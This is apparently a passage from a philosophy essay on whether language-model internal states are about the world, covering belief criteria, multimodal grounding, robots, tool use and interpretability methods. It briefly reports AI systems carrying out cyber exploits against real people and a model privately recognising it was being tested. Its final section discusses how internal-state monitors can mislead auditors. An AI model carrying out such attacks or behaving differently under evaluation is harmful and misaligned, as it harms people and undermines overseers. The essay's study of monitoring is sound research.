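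Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four criteria for calling an internal state belief-like. It should be accurate about facts we would expect the model to have learned. It should be coherent, so that a statement and its negation don't both count as true. It should be uniform, working the same way for geography as for medicine. And the model should use it in producing its output. The last two criteria resemble Dennett's second and third clauses. A truth state that worked only for short sentences about cities would be sensitive to differences that have no bearing on truth, and one that affected nothing would carry information that the model didn't use.

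The criteria are a good guide to which experiments to do, but they may not always distinguish a state that tracks the truth from one that tracks what educated people believe. The latter could also be mostly accurate, coherent, uniform and useful for predicting text. The best test cases are those in which popular opinion is wrong and the model has had a chance to learn the difference. One example is the common belief that Sydney, not Canberra, is the capital of Australia. Even then, a model that writes fiction needs to track what a character would say as well as what is true, and a probe could find either.

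### Pictures, tools and sponges

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) compares language to a codebook whose entries get their content from the receiver's senses. A model without sensors has to infer the content of each entry from its neighbours. If a model also takes in photographs, the same internal state may respond to the word "coconut" and to pictures of the fruit from many angles. Those signals have little in common except their connection to coconuts, which is the sort of variety that Dretske and Bennett looked for.

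Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. One common way to train a model on pictures is to have it predict whether an image and a caption belong together. The pictures reach the model as arrays of numbers, just as text does, and it is trained to match one signal with another. It could do this well without any state whose function is to track the objects pictured. This is a good reason not to assume that adding images solves the problem, although a state that both words and pictures can produce is harder to explain as merely tracking text.

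Models trained on different tasks also provide evidence. Huh and colleagues propose, in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that large models develop similar internal representations because they are all approximating the same reality. They found that the similarity increased with model size, even between image models and text models. Landau and Keren object that similarity in how two models organise their inputs doesn't show what either model represents. They also report that much of the apparent similarity disappeared when Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance similarities in larger models. The remaining similarity was mostly local, such as in which items are near neighbours. This weaker result still suggests that text preserves some of the structure of the visible world.

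Acting changes more than seeing does, because the model's success then depends on what happens in the world. Williams mentions SayCan, a 2022 robot system that uses a language model to turn requests into steps. Given "I spilled my drink, can you help?", it can locate a sponge, pick it up and take it to the spill. If the robot brings an apple, the spill remains, however probable the word "apple" was. But separate components of SayCan judged which actions were possible in the room, so the language model was still working with words. To say that the language model's states are about sponges, we would need to show that they help the robot find and fetch sponges, and that learning or selection has kept them for that reason.

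Tools have a similar effect, even without a body. A model that runs commands on a computer gets an error message if a file isn't there, and it can try something else, as Theo does when he reads a road sign. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's model Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems. An attack works only if the target has the weakness it exploits, whatever anyone has written about it, so its success depends on a fact about a particular machine. The model still acts on a signal, the message it receives, but an animal's internal state can be about a leopard even though only light from the leopard reaches its eyes.

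### Reading a model's states

Interpretability researchers try to read such states directly. Lindsey explains that Anthropic's team used to aim for a full account of the mechanisms inside neural networks, but now prioritizes work that can help with safety within about six to eighteen months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

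One reason for the change is that a model's written reasoning may reveal less than it used to. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. When it does this, someone who wants to know what it is doing has to inspect its internal activity.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues describe one method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), which uses two copies of a language model. The first learns to turn a list of numbers from inside the original model into an English description, and the second learns to recover the numbers from the description. Training rewards the pair when the recovered numbers are close to the originals. The researchers used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some cases, the descriptions indicated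 that the model thought it was being tested, though it hadn't written this down.

The training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable. If the first copy always wrote "pineapple" instead of "coconut", and the second copy read "pineapple" as "coconut", they would recover the numbers equally well. Presumably the descriptions are in ordinary English because both copies began as models of English. We therefore can't tell from good reconstruction alone that a description gives the right content, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings by other methods.

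A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, uses a single linear calculation at each layer to list words for the concepts the model seems to represent there. Its readings can be noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that discards the groups of activity that give poor readings and filters out spurious words. In their tests, this version was better than the original at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

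Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Some of these monitors' errors may be technical, and better tools could remove them, but others could come from the disjunction problem. Suppose a monitor reports that a model's state means "this is a test". The state might instead mean "this is worded like a test", and in most tests both are true. Auditors could distinguish the two by giving the model real requests worded like tests, and tests worded like real requests that still contain some other clue that they are tests. If the state follows the wording in both cases, a monitor that translates it as "this is a test" will mislead the people who rely on it, even if it measures the state perfectly.
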